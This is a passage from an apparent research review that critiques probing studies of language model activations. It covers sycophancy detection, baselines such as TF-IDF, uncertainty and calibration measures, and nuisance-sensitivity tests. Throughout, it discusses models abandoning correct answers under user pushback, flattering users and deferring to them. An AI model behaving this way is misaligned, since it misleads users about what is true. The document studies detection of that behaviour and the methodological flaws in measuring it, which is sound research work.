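| Qwen-based, 1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% | 2.9 | 3.1 |
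| Falcon-H1R, 7B | 67.2% | 75.9% | −8.7 | negative |

*Sycophantic Anchors* describes both Qwen models as roughly tied with TF-IDF at low thresholds and ahead at high ones, and treats this as a sign that strong commitment involves more than the text. The 7B model fits that pattern, but the 1.5B model's lead over TF-IDF hardly changed across thresholds.

The low threshold makes these numbers harder to interpret. At 0.2, a sentence becomes an anchor if the number of correct reruns out of 20 changes by at least four. If the true chance of a correct answer is one half both before and after the sentence, two batches of 20 will differ by at least four about 27% of the time. They will differ by at least ten, as the 0.50 threshold requires, only about 0.2% of the time. Many anchors at the low threshold may therefore be due to chance, and these will be most common in conversations where the model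 is undecided. A probe that detects when the model is undecided could pick out many of these anchors without detecting any movement toward the user.

Leakage between training and test sentences is another possible problem. The researchers split the data at random and don't describe keeping each conversation's sentences on the same side of the split, so a probe could benefit from recognising a conversation from training. TF-IDF could benefit too, but probably less, especially if it received only the sentence being classified.

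The researchers also tried a much simpler control, predicting sycophancy from the presence of the word "user", which was only 50% to 56% accurate. They took this as confirmation that vocabulary alone doesn't explain the probes' results, but it suggests only that one word isn't enough. TF-IDF, which also uses only vocabulary, was 72% to 77% accurate on the same models.

Falcon's result may be due to its hybrid architecture, in which some components, called state-space layers, carry information forward in their own memory. The researchers suggest that the sycophancy signal is in this memory, where a probe on the residual stream can't detect it. However, their figures for Falcon conflict. The main results report 79.3% accuracy for a probe at layer 34, while the discussion reports exactly 50% for probes at that layer and a signal only at layer 15. Until someone resolves this conflict, the negative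 gap is better evidence of a problem with the Falcon probes than of where Falcon stores the signal.

The researchers also tried to predict how strongly the model leaned toward the user's suggestion. At the end of each sentence, they added "the answer is" and took the logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the suggested answer's. In the tsunami conversation, this log ratio fell from +5.4 to −2.4 at the anchor. They report an R² of up to 0.74 for a small neural network reading the Llama-based model's activations, meaning that its predictions accounted for up to 74% of the variation in the log ratio. A linear predictor reached 0.46 on the same activations and 0.14 on Falcon's.

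*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) explains that if a probe is flexible enough, its success may mostly reflect what the probe itself can learn. The activations of the Llama-based model clearly contain information about how far it leans toward the user, but much of that information is in a form that a single direction can't capture. The experiment also had no word-count control, and a sentence that announces a leaning would help any text classifier predict that leaning.

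### Before the reply

A probe on the last token of the prompt can't detect an apology, because the model hasn't written one yet. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives avoiding contamination from the words of the answer as a reason for reading activations there. If such a probe predicts whether the model will give in, the activations must contain some information about the outcome before the model writes its reply. An accurate prediction from before the reply is therefore stronger evidence than an equally accurate one from afterwards.

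Probing the last token before the reply still leaves some room for error. At the last layer, the vector at this token is one linear step away from the scores the model uses to choose its first word. A probe there may be detecting that the reply is about to start with "You're", as in "You're right", which predicts politeness but not necessarily a changed answer. The labels therefore have to record whether the final answer changed. The forcefulness of the user's objection may also predict the outcome from the prompt's wording alone, without the model's activations.

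Balp-Straffon and colleagues obtained the most accurate reading before a reply. They studied conflicts between a system prompt and a user over format and style, so a model that follows the user isn't necessarily deferring to the user's view on anything. However, computer programs can check the outcome, for example by testing whether a reply is valid JSON, a format for structured data. This removes the need for a judge who might be swayed by tone.

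The benchmark has 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, each run in both orders, with five phrasings for the system's instruction and five for the user's. Llama 3.1 8B obeyed the system prompt in 10% of conflicts, so Balp-Straffon and colleagues balanced the two outcomes before fitting probes. When they shuffled the labels, the balanced accuracy of their best probe fell from 0.97 to about 0.5, as expected if the original accuracy reflected a real pattern.

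Shuffling is particularly important for small datasets. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used only 100 prompts, with 8,192 activations for each, and repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to measure how well it did by chance. But shuffling doesn't rule out that a probe relies on the prompt's wording. If one phrasing of an instruction makes the model follow the user more often, that phrasing predicts the real labels but not the shuffled ones, just as a genuine internal signal would.

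The more relevant control is Balp-Straffon and colleagues' logistic regression on the design of each prompt, which reached 0.80 without activations. The probe's relevant gain is therefore the 17 points over this control, rather than the 47 points over guessing.

Even 17 points may be an overestimate, because the control leaves out combinations of features. Suppose a model prefers plain prose to JSON regardless of who asks. If the system asks for JSON and the user asks for prose, the model follows the user, and if they swap requests, it follows the system. Now suppose the model also prefers bullets to numbered lists, and the benchmark lists bullets first in that pair. The same swap then has the opposite effect. A logistic regression with one weight for each pair and one for the order can't represent both preferences, for the same reason that it can't learn "one or the other, but not both".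 Activations can encode these combinations. A table of which side the model usually follows, for each pair in each order, would be a harder control to beat.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues found similar peaks for two other models, 0.95 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 for gpt-oss-20b. However, Qwen's peak was at the last token of the reply and gpt-oss's was at the first. A JSON object starts with an opening brace and ends with a closing one, so in the conflict involving JSON the probe might only need to recognise punctuation. These results show that researchers can read the outcome from a reply that is complete or under way, but they don't replicate the Llama finding.

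Probes for these two models also transferred poorly between categories of conflict. Qwen probes trained on one category and tested on another had an average balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing. Even within a category, the average was only 0.68. The poor transfer is evidence against a single general direction for "the user wins", which should have let a probe trained on formatting conflicts do better than guessing on conflicts about tone.

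Readings taken before the reply have been much less successful when the conflict is over facts. Aamir and Bin Adil barely beat guessing on their trivia questions, although they tested only two small models. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) extends this work to eight models and finds a usable direction only in models above a certain size. Its search of up to 1,920 attention heads per model found no more signal in them than the residual stream would predict, whereas *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* reports signals concentrated in a few heads in the middle layers.

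*Sycophantic Anchors* also tested probes at the end of the prompt, where they were 55% to 68% accurate, compared with 73% to 78% at the anchors. The researchers conclude that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt doesn't determine it. Accuracy does increase, but the comparison puts the earlier probe at a disadvantage. Every sentence in a conversation follows the same prompt, so a probe at the end of that prompt has to give them all the same score. It couldn't tell an anchor from a neutral sentence in the same conversation even if the prompt had already settled the final answer. A fairer test would use the prompt's activations to predict the final answer.

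A similar problem affects a comparison in *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene or stay out. Probes beat a TF-IDF classifier only modestly before the models reasoned, but by a wide margin afterwards. *Why2Speak* attributes the increase to information that develops during reasoning and can't be recovered from the prompt. This is plausible, but the classifier had only the prompt, while the later probe could also draw on the model's written reasoning. Giving the classifier that reasoning too would show how much of the new information was in the text.

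### When the prompt gives the answer away

Reading activations before the reply offers little protection if the researchers have put the label in the prompt. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) propose that sycophancy has three modes: agreeing out of warmth, agreeing to win approval, and agreeing to avoid conflict. They wrote a persona for each mode, plus a neutral one, and had Gemma 2 9B play every persona in 948 situations involving social pressure. In one situation, a respected doctor praises Sarah, a patient with private worries about her treatment. The three sycophantic personas thank the doctor and don't mention the worries, while the neutral persona raises them.

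Jain and colleagues probed the last token of the prompt and identified the persona with 100% accuracy from layer 14 onward. An LLM judge that saw only the replies picked the right persona 57.8% of the time from five options, the fifth being an anti-sycophantic control. They conclude that the modes are distinct inside the model even though the resulting behaviours are hard to tell apart.

The probe and the judge had very different information, though. The probe used activations from a prompt that contained the persona's instructions, and these were identical in every prompt for a given mode. One persona is "highly risk-averse" and another is "socially savvy", so a program that searched the prompt for either phrase would also be 100% accurate. The judge had to infer the mode from the reply. This harder task explains most of the gap between 100% and 57.8%, and there is little reason to attribute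 the gap to anything hidden in the model.

Jain and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote 80 new scenarios without personas, 20 for each mode and 20 neutral ones, and fitted new probes to them. These probes distinguished the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 and 100% at layer 22, so the probes don't need a persona prompt.

But the content of the new scenarios can also reveal the mode, because each mode has a different trigger: a vulnerable person seeking reassurance for warmth, a chance of promotion or recognition for approval, and an angry or threatening counterpart for conflict avoidance. A probe that detects anger could identify the conflict-avoidant mode even if the model were not about to yield. Jain and colleagues don't report a word-count classifier for these scenarios, and one might do very well because the triggers are so different. They also based the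 labels on how they designed each scenario, and they don't report checking whether the model gave in. In their limitations section, they acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the text of the situations.

In a more demanding test, Jain and colleagues trained a probe on the persona prompts and applied it to the scenarios without personas. Its accuracy at layer 18 was initially 35%, compared with 33% for guessing among three modes. The persona instructions had shifted all the activations greatly, so they rescaled each set of activations to have the same mean and spread. Accuracy then rose to 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22.

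The 82% result is the experiment's best evidence that something beyond the persona's exact wording transfers to the new scenarios. But it comes from the best of six layers, tested on only 60 scenarios, and the other five scored between 45% and 65%. The personas and scenarios also share some vocabulary by design, since both describe approval, reassurance or backlash. Training a TF-IDF classifier on the persona prompts and testing it on the new scenarios would show how much of the transfer comes from shared words.

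### How much TF-IDF can rule out

In these comparisons, TF-IDF is a weak stand-in for everything the text reveals. It ignores word order and has trouble capturing how two parts of a conversation relate. For example, "It fell in 1991" is a concession if the model had earlier said 1989, but a refusal to change its answer if it had said 1991. Baez and colleagues trained their classifier on the replies alone, so it had no access to the earlier answer. Even with the full conversation, word counts wouldn't show which speaker gave which year.

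A TF-IDF classifier also has to learn about each word from the labelled replies alone. If "sorry" appears in the training replies and "apologies" only in the test replies, the classifier gets nothing from the second word. The language model learned in its own training that the two words are related, and a probe on its activations benefits from this. With around a thousand labelled replies, this advantage could easily account for a few hundredths of AUROC, including some of the probe's lead over TF-IDF in Llama.

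*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) treats a word-count classifier as a lower bound on performance and compares its probes with language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task. Another improvement is to try several text classifiers and report the best one. For probes that detect unsafe prompts, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests text classifiers that use single words, pairs of adjacent words, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length. Character sequences did best. They can match parts of words, so a classifier can use the overlap between "apologise" and "apologies".

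Researchers could test more directly whether the answering model's activations contain information that the text doesn't. They could give the same conversation, cut off at the same token, to a different frozen model and fit a probe to that model's activations. The second model also represents word order and related words, but it has no access to the answering model's internal state. If both probes were equally accurate, the text would be enough to explain the result. If the answering model's probe were clearly more accurate, the result would be harder to attribute to wording, particularly if the other model were at least as capable. None of the four main experiments here reports this comparison.

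A tie with TF-IDF is also ambiguous. The Gemma probe may have relied on the same phrases as the TF-IDF classifier, or it may have detected the change of position in a dataset where those phrases almost always accompanied it. Overall accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities, but the replies on which the classifiers disagree might. In the high-stakes experiments, combining a probe with a language-model baseline often worked better than using either alone, which suggests that they made different mistakes. For deference, the most informative disagreements would be over polite replies that hold firm and blunt ones that give in. Researchers can create both by editing the wording without changing the answer.

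## Experiments that read uncertainty from activations

Huang and Zhang's results suggest that a probe meant to detect deference may partly detect doubt. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) also reports that uncertainty raised the rate at which models abandoned their first answer under pushback, by an average of 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points depending on the dataset. Researchers need a measure of uncertainty to tell deference and doubt apart, but they use "uncertainty" to mean several different things.

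Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times when the Berlin Wall fell. One measure of uncertainty is how much the answers vary. Semantic entropy turns this into a number by grouping the replies by meaning and calculating

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of replies in group i. If all ten replies give 1989, H is 0, however much their phrasing differs. If five give 1989 and five give 1991, H is ln 2, or about 0.69. Ignoring the phrasing makes sense because, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) found, variation in phrasing within one meaning is only weakly related to whether the answer is correct.

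A model can hedge in all ten replies and still give 1989 every time, so its wording can suggest a different level of certainty from its samples. Neither guarantees accuracy, because a model that flatly states 1991 ten times is consistent and sounds certain but is wrong.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The Brier score instead compares each confidence with the outcome:

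Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a confidence of 50% in every answer gives a score of 0.25.

Suppose a model gets eight out of ten questions right, and three probes estimate its chance of being right on each:

| Confidence the probe gives | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
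| 80% for every answer | 0.16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100% for every answer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 60% for right answers, 50% for wrong ones | 0.18 | 0.42 | 1 |

A probe can look good or bad depending on which measure a paper reports. The probe that always gives 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't help find the two errors. The probe that gives 60% or 50% separates every right answer from every wrong one, even though its calibration is by far the worst. The Brier score penalises both faults, so a single Brier score doesn't show which one a probe has.

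### A direction for sounding unsure

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents how unsure its answers sound. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B short factual questions, with a prompt designed to elicit uncertainty, and had a larger Llama model score how much doubt each answer expressed. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" would score higher than "Bournemouth". They averaged the scores over several answers to each question and selected the questions with the highest and lowest averages. The direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token of the question, scaled to length 1.

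The activations are read before the model writes any hedges, but the direction may still detect something about the questions. If models hedge more on obscure topics, the direction could partly separate obscure questions from familiar ones. A word-count classifier trained on the questions would show how much of the separation this explains. Ji and colleagues extracted the direction separately from three question sets and got similar results from the middle layers onward, so it isn't specific to one set.

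Ji and colleagues also found that how unsure a model sounds often doesn't match how much its answers vary. In Llama, the correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy was 0.59 on one question set, 0.38 on another and only 0.05 on the third. Part of this mismatch arises because semantic entropy measures differences in meaning, so a model that replies "I don't know" ten times has an entropy of 0. Ji and colleagues were concerned about the opposite mismatch, in which a model words its answer confidently but gives different answers when asked again, and they found that many of these confident answers were false.

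Combining verbal uncertainty with semantic entropy usually predicted false answers better than semantic entropy alone, but the gain varied. For Llama, AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.797 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 0.712 to 0.757 on PopQA, another question set. These comparisons favour verbal uncertainty because Ji and colleagues counted refusals to answer as not false, so a score that predicts "I don't know" predicts part of the label by definition.

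In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing false answers. The detection methods flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident errors, although readers need more help with the confident errors. For errors that persisted across rephrasings of the question, signals from inside the model were more informative than signals from its output.

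Ji and colleagues then adjusted the feature by adding its direction to the model's activations when a detector flagged a likely false answer. The amount they added was proportional to how far the model's semantic uncertainty exceeded its verbal uncertainty. Averaged over the three question sets, Llama's confident errors fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of questions, while refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9% and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%.

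Confident errors fell by 10.1 points. About two thirds of that drop came from a 6.7-point fall in the total share of wrong answers, hedged or not. Since correct answers didn't increase, those 6.7 points went to refusals. The other 3.4 points were wrong answers that now came with a hedge, which was the more nuanced result that Ji and colleagues wanted.

Adding a random vector of similar strength also reduced confident errors. On TriviaQA, it cut them from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the verbal direction. On the other two datasets, the random vector was less than half as effective. The verbal direction does control how unsure the model sounds, but some of the improvement comes from simply disturbing the activations.

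The method depends on knowing how uncertain the model is, which normally requires sampling many answers. Ji and colleagues replaced the samples with probes that estimated both kinds of uncertainty from the last token of the question. This takes much less compute, but with the probes, the rate of confident errors on TriviaQA fell by only one percentage point, to 22.3%.

### Stated confidence and accuracy

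Models can also state their confidence as a number. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted one probe to a model's stated confidence and another to its accuracy. The cosine similarity between the probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so by this measure the two are nearly unrelated. But the angle between two directions depends on the units of the activations, as Yao and colleagues warned, and probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated scores.

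A comparison in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) avoids this problem by using predictions instead of angles. Just before a model answered, its activations accounted for 39% of the variation in its stated confidence and 58% in a separate, calibrated measure of confidence. Most of what the activations predicted about one measure could not be predicted from the other. The same activations predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59.

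*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence mainly reflected whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain, so a probe trained on stated confidence may be a poor measure of accuracy. The answers in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) were typically a few tokens long and contained no words such as "maybe" or "probably", so hedging can't explain the directions that the researchers found for stated confidence.

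### Probes for whether an answer is right

*Calibrating LLM Judges* trains linear regression probes to estimate whether a judge model has picked the better of two responses. The probes learn directly from whether the judge's verdicts were right, by minimising the Brier score. The training data came from two collections. One has about 12,700 pairs in which one response is objectively correct. The other has about 10,200 pairs that people had compared, and a verdict there counts as right if it matches the person's preference.

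The researchers tested the probes on held-out data from these collections and on two new benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench. These are the calibration errors for three of the judges, where lower is better:

| Judge | Confidence from | Objectively correct pairs | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B | Stated number | 0.174 | 0.188 | 0.038 |
| Llama 8B | Probe | 0.075 | 0.119 | 0.145 |
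| Llama 70B | Stated number | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Llama 70B | Probe | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | Stated number | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Qwen 32B | Probe | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.106 |

The probes were much better calibrated on the first two datasets and worse on RewardBench. The judges are more accurate on RewardBench, so the high confidence they usually state is about right there. The probes were trained on harder material and gave estimates that were too low. The researchers argue that this caution is useful in fields like medicine and law, where false confidence is harmful. But the probes' calibration depends on how hard the questions are, so someone using them on new material wouldn't know in advance whether to trust the percentages.

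The comparison with stated confidence also favours the probes. They were trained on thousands of verdicts labelled right or wrong, while the stated confidences were not adjusted at all. If a judge is right only 75% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%, a researcher with the same labels could replace 95% with 75%. This correction doesn't require activations, and it might remove much of the probes' advantage.

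AUROC is a useful check here because a correction that keeps the answers in the same order doesn't change it. On JudgeBench, AUROCs across seven judges ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 for the probes and from 0.47 to 0.69 for stated confidence. For Llama 70B, the two were nearly equal at 0.58. The probes were far better than the judges at estimating how often verdicts were right overall, but only slightly better at identifying the wrong ones. Even this small advantage may come from doubts the judges had already put into words.

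*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) compares activations with the probability that a model gives to its chosen option on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Using activations raised the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers from 0.809 to 0.812 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.650 to 0.829 for Qwen3-8B. The gain for Ministral 8B was not statistically significant.

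The answer to the question in Dakhmouche and colleagues' title therefore depends on the language model. Qwen3-8B's activations contained a lot of information about correctness that its top probability did not capture, and Llama's contained very little. The method of reading the activations mattered less. Dakhmouche and colleagues modelled how each layer's activations follow from the previous layer's, with one model for right answers and one for wrong answers, and checked which fitted a new answer better. In Qwen3-8B, this raised AUROC by only 0.0002 over a classifier on the raw activations.

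Even Qwen3-8B's large gain might shrink against a stronger baseline. The activation methods were trained on almost 100,000 labelled questions, while the baseline used a single probability without any training. A classifier trained on the probabilities of all four options would be harder to beat. The TriviaQA results also compare trained probes with an untrained baseline. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, and semantic entropy, which doesn't learn from the labels, reached 0.79 to 0.84.

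### Questions that divide people

In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how unsure people are, rather than how unsure the model is. They used 421 general-knowledge questions that older adults had answered by choosing among four options. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of those choices, which is low if nearly everyone picks the same answer, such as the Beatles as Paul McCartney's band, and high if people split evenly among the four options.

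Moore and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the last token's activations at each layer. In Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between its predictions and the human entropy peaked at about 0.6, compared with 0.32 for the best measure based on the model's output probabilities. They conclude that models' uncertainty resembles people's more than the models' outputs show.

That may be true, but the regression was trained on the human answers, while the output measures were not. Questions that divide people could also share content, such as unusual names, that a classifier might detect in the text. Even a perfect probe of this kind would measure whether people disagree about a question, which the model itself might still answer reliably.

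### The entropy baseline

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) makes the fairest comparison of this kind, giving a simple output measure the same training labels as its probe. The paper tests whether a model's confidence changes with details that shouldn't matter. One of its physics problems gives an object's mass and speed, mentions the floor area of the laboratory, and asks for the kinetic energy. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules whether the floor was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. But the probability it gave to that answer was almost two thirds lower at 80 square metres than at 10.

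The benchmark has 155 problems, each in four versions that differ in one such detail. A computer algebra program confirmed that the detail can't affect the answer. Mishra and colleagues called a problem sensitive if the probability of the right answer fell by about 40% or more from the base version to any other version. Half of the 140 problems they labelled were sensitive for Qwen.

They trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which problems were sensitive, and compared it with other predictors on 135 problems:

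| Predictor | Information it uses | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe trained to predict correct answers | Activations | 0.766 |
| Probe trained to predict sensitivity | Activations | 0.760 |
| Fitted entropy | Next-token probabilities | 0.727 |
| Comparing two versions | The model's two outputs | 0.668 |
| TF-IDF | Words of the problem | 0.651 |
| Classifier on written reasoning | The model's reasoning | 0.599 |
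| LLM judge without training examples | Text only | 0.480 |

The entropy baseline applies the same formula as semantic entropy to the model's probabilities for its next token. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. A small classifier then learns from the labels how entropy relates to sensitivity.

The probe's lead over fitted entropy is 0.033. To see whether that could be chance, Mishra and colleagues randomly resampled the problems 10,000 times and scored both predictors on each resample. Some resamples are easier than others, so scoring the predictors on different ones would have added noise to the difference. The 95% interval for the lead ran from −0.074 to +0.141. The probe could be somewhat worse than entropy or clearly better, and 135 problems are too few to tell which.

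The lead over the judge is 0.28, more than eight times as large, but the judge did no better than chance. It had little chance of doing well, because it had to predict how one particular model would react to each problem without any examples of how that model had reacted to others. Sensitivity depends on the model, as only 25 of Qwen's 70 sensitive problems were also sensitive for Llama 3.1 8B.

The probe and its AUROC are the same in all three comparisons, so what the experiment seems to show depends on the baseline. Someone who saw only the judge's result would conclude that you have to look inside a model to detect this problem. The TF-IDF result supports a narrower conclusion, that the activations contain more information than a simple classifier can get from the words of the problem. The entropy result leaves open whether the activations add anything to the probabilities the model already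 computes.

Other measures don't clearly favor either the probe or entropy. The probe had a slightly better Brier score, 0.204 compared with 0.214 for entropy. Giving every problem the same probability would score about 0.25. Entropy had the lower calibration error. When both were set to wrongly flag 10% of the stable problems, entropy missed 64% of the sensitive ones and the probe missed 71%. The probe's AUROC is also the best result from 28 layers and isn't corrected for that selection.

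It is also unclear what the probe detects. A probe trained only to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly predicted sensitivity just as well, probably because sensitive problems are often hard. When Mishra and colleagues removed the part of the sensitivity score that correctness explained, the remainder still had an AUROC of 0.738, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation. But 71% of the test problems were built on templates similar to those of training problems, which could have helped the probe identify types of problem. Mishra and colleagues conclude from the probe's most confident mistakes that it identified the type of problem well but often failed to detect whether the irrelevant number was close to the answer, even though close numbers produced the largest effects.

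### Hedging out of courtesy

People often hedge even when they have no doubts. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes research showing that speakers hedge to be polite, and hedge more with people of higher status, such as a manager or teacher. For example, someone who is certain that you misunderstood a paragraph may still say "You might have misunderstood this paragraph." *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that research on hedging in model-written text hasn't distinguished this performed hesitancy from real doubt.

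A model can learn the habit from its training text alone. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on Classical Chinese, the literary language of imperial China. In these texts, officials often begin with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer.

The model could distinguish real history from invented history to some extent. Its perplexity, which is higher for text the model finds less likely, was on average 2.39 times as high for invented events as for real ones. Yet it expressed ignorance more often on familiar kinds of question (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). Chen and colleagues explain that the familiar questions resembled exchanges in which officials use stock phrases to profess ignorance, while the unfamiliar ones gave the model no such pattern to follow.

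The minister's formula sounds deferential, but it doesn't express doubt or shift his answer toward anyone else's view. A direction fitted to hedging in this model might give higher uncertainty scores to the questions the model knew more about. A deference probe trained on humble wording would have the same problem, since it would score the minister as deferential for giving his own opinion politely.

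The evidence for this reversal is limited, and Chen and colleagues call the result suggestive. The two rates are averages over seven snapshots of a single training run, so the snapshots aren't independent. The model also hadn't been trained to act as an assistant, and that training changes how models hedge.

In assistants, hedges carry some information about confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) studied 13 models on 11 datasets. For each hedging phrase, they calculated the average consistency of a model's sampled answers when it used that phrase. These averages predicted the model's consistency on new questions from the same dataset with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29 across datasets.

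Much of the information came from whether the model hedged at all. The order of Qwen3-32B's phrases by confidence was nearly the same on different datasets, with a correlation of 0.88, when "no hedge" counted as a phrase. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.27. A probe trained to tell "perhaps" from "probably" in this model would learn a distinction that has little stable connection to how consistent the model's answers are.

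### Deference and uncertainty in one model

To show that a deference probe isn't just detecting doubt, researchers would need to measure deference and doubt in the same model. Tran (2026) comes close in *Not One Belief*. Tran trained an uncertainty probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, froze the probe's weights, and applied it again after the user pushed back in the next message.

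In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when a wrong answer changed to the right one, as it should, but it also rose when the model repeated a wrong answer. Tran concludes that the score reflects whether an answer persists, not whether it is true. Part of the pattern could come from how the probe was fitted, because a probe trained to give low scores to a set of wrong answers will tend to score the same questions higher on a second reading. On questions the probe hadn't seen in training, the result held up in Qwen2.5-7B but not in four other models.

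Other signs of confidence changed in different ways during the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. Its stated confidence fell over time, even when its accuracy stayed the same. The probability it assigned to its own wording often rose. Tran also asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability of "true". This probability barely changed except when the model deferred to the user by switching from a right answer to a wrong one the user had suggested. It then fell by 0.85 on average, so the model gave its new answer almost no chance of being true. Ordinary doubt about the first answer would not easily explain this, but Tran didn't fit a direction for deference that could be compared with the correctness probe.

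Research on deference, conversely, lacks measurements of uncertainty. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* reports AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.78 for directions that separate giving in from holding firm in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Comparing conversations about the same question rules out differences in difficulty between questions as an explanation. But one objection may raise more doubt than another about the same answer, and the directions could be detecting that difference in doubt. The researchers didn't fit an uncertainty direction to test this.

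Vennemeyer and colleagues fit several directions in one model. The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers (cosine similarity of about 0.99) and nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (about 0.07). Praise had its own direction throughout. They did not study uncertainty. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that directions for critical roles, such as a scientist or a contrarian, reduced sycophancy while being nearly perpendicular to a sycophancy direction. However, the doubt in these roles is part of the character, and a model playing a contrarian can object to an answer even when the model's own uncertainty is low.

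None of these studies separates a deference direction from an uncertainty direction in the same model. An experiment to do so could start like Huang and Zhang's, by sampling the model's verdict on each question many times before applying any pressure. On questions where all the samples agreed, a deference probe should still predict whether the model will defer under pressure. An uncertainty probe should distinguish those questions from the ones where the samples disagreed, before the user has said anything about the answer.

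## Tests of what a probe score responds to

Attributes other than deference and doubt could also raise a deference score. Models that give in may also apologise more, compliment the user or write longer replies, and a probe could respond to any of these. Klein calls such an attribute a nuisance, meaning something distinct from the target that may occur alongside it. As in the example with yielding and politeness, a probe can have a perfect AUROC and still respond to a nuisance.

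A probe score that also responds to apologies can cause serious errors when researchers compare models. Suppose a score adds 1 point if a reply gives in and 0.8 if it apologises. Its AUROC for detecting replies that give in is 1, as it would be with any apology bonus below 1. Suppose also that two assistants each give in on 30% of questions, but one apologises in 20% of its replies and the other in 70%. A score based only on whether the assistant gave in would average 0.30 for both. With the apology bonus, the averages are 0.46 and 0.86, so the more apologetic assistant looks nearly twice as deferential.

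Psychologists have long had the same problem with questionnaires. They call it construct validity, which is whether the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the concept it is named after. Part of that evidence is discriminant, meaning that the score shouldn't depend on a neighbouring concept once the target is held fixed. If deference and politeness go together, a deference score may well rise with politeness across all conversations, but it shouldn't do so among replies that don't defer.

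### Editing only the nuisance

Klein tested for this dependence in two frozen models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, using four pairs of target and nuisance. In restaurant reviews, the target was whether the reviewer liked the service, and the nuisance was whether they liked the food. In short biographies, the target was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was gender. The other two pairs used Amazon reviews. In both, the target was whether the opinion was negative, and the nuisance was either negation words such as "not" and "never" or first-person words such as "I".

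For each combination, Klein fitted 70 ordinary probes per model at seven depths, using the difference of means, logistic regression and partial least squares. Klein also varied how often the nuisance accompanied the target in the training data. The two opinions in a restaurant review agreed 90% of the time in the most correlated version and half the time in the balanced version.

The test texts came in pairs that differed only in the nuisance. Crowd workers had written the restaurant pairs for an earlier dataset. The language model gpt-oss-120b edited the other texts, for example by adding "I" to "Received this book promptly". As a placebo, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms. Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in score when the nuisance flips, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. A sensitivity of 1 means changing the nuisance moves the score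 as much as changing the target class.

Many of the probes trained on correlated data had an AUROC statistically equivalent to the best one. Their sensitivities varied widely:

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
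| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

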